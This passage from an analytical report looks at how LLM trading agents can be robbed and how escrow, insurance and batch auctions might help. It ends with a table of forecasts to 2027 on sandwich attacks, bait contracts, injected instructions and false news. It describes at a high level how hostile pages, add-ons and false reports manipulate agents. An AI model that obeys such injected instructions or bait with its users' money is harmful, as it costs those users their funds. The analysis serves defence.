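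Holding payments in escrow is more promising for agents that buy services. Under Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, a smart contract holds the buyer's money until an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. Mao and colleagues warn that the evaluator may itself be an agent that someone can deceive or bribe. Escrow also does little to protect an agent that buys a worthless token, since the seller delivers the token it promised.

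Insurance would leave the attack possible but compensate the victim. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two crypto companies proposed in April 2026. For simple jobs, the standard holds the agent's fee in escrow until the work is done. For jobs such as currency trading, the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, so the provider has to post collateral, and an underwriter can promise to repay losses in return for a premium.

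The proposal argues that better models make failure less likely but can't guarantee against it, whereas a contract can. It acknowledges that pricing the risk will be the hard part. An insurer needs to know how often agents lose money, and payment counts full of fictitious transactions would make losses look rarer than they are. Losses may also come all at once, since one false report could deceive a thousand agents running on the same model and leave the insurer with a thousand claims to pay on the same day. Insurance would do most to reduce predation if insurers refused to cover agents that lack spending caps and lists of approved contracts.

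Some exchanges also collect trades for a short time and execute them together at a single price, so a bot gains nothing by going first. Traders can get partial protection now through private routing or order-flow auctions. Mao and colleagues estimate that private routing adds 50–200 milliseconds and an auction 300–800 milliseconds. They consider auctions too slow for arbitrage, but the delay would matter little for a language model that takes several seconds to decide. None of these measures can protect an agent from a bait contract, an injected instruction or false news. A rule that covers a single block would also miss attacks spread over several blocks, which are now the most common kind on Solana.

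### Four forecasts

The forecasts below are inferences from this evidence and don't come from any of the studies. The confidence levels are judgements.

| Attack | Forecast | Period | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | LLM agents lose less than 0.1% of what they trade on Ethereum and Base | Through December 2027 | 85% | A study of known agent wallets that finds a higher rate |
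| Bait contracts | One attacker's bait takes at least $100,000 from LLM agents trading without approval | By December 2027 | 60% | No such case by then, after a systematic search of known agent wallets |
| Injected instructions | One page, message or add-on takes money from at least 100 agents | By December 2027 | 60% | No such case by then, after wallet providers have checked their records |
| False news | No large US stock falls by 5% or more mainly because LLM agents acted on a false report | Through December 2027 | 90% | An official reconstruction of trading that blames agents for such a fall |

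The sandwich forecast would hold even if agents lost almost $100 per $100,000 traded, far more than the average trader's loss of about $3.70 in Flashbots' corrected figure for Ethereum. Individual agents that trade obscure tokens with loose slippage tolerances could lose much more. The forecast excludes Solana, where measured losses are much larger.

The main uncertainty in the bait-contract forecast is whether LLM agents will hold enough money to steal. The 104 attacks on MEV bots that Yang and colleagues confirmed took an average of about $27,000 each, and those bots usually held more than a customer's agent does. To take a total of $100,000, a trap would have to work on either one large LLM-run wallet or hundreds of small ones. The forecast is more likely than not to come true because attackers already know how to build such traps and an LLM agent can be persuaded as well as baited. It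 will probably be wrong if most agents soon trade only tokens on approved lists.

The forecast for injected instructions is about the number of victims, not the total loss, which could be only a few hundred dollars. One large theft from a single agent is also likely but would not count. Hostile websites and add-ons already exist, and developers often install add-ons without reading them closely. The forecast is uncertain mostly because such an attack could succeed without anyone confirming it.

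To move a large company's share price, a false report would have to reach agents that own far more stock than the 300 agents in the simulated crash. Other traders would also have a reason to buy once they realised the report was false. The danger is much greater for small tokens and thinly traded stocks. There is about an even chance that, by the end of 2027, a false report will lead LLM agents to push the price of one of these down by at least 5%. Only brokers and exchanges have the records needed to prove that agents caused such a fall.
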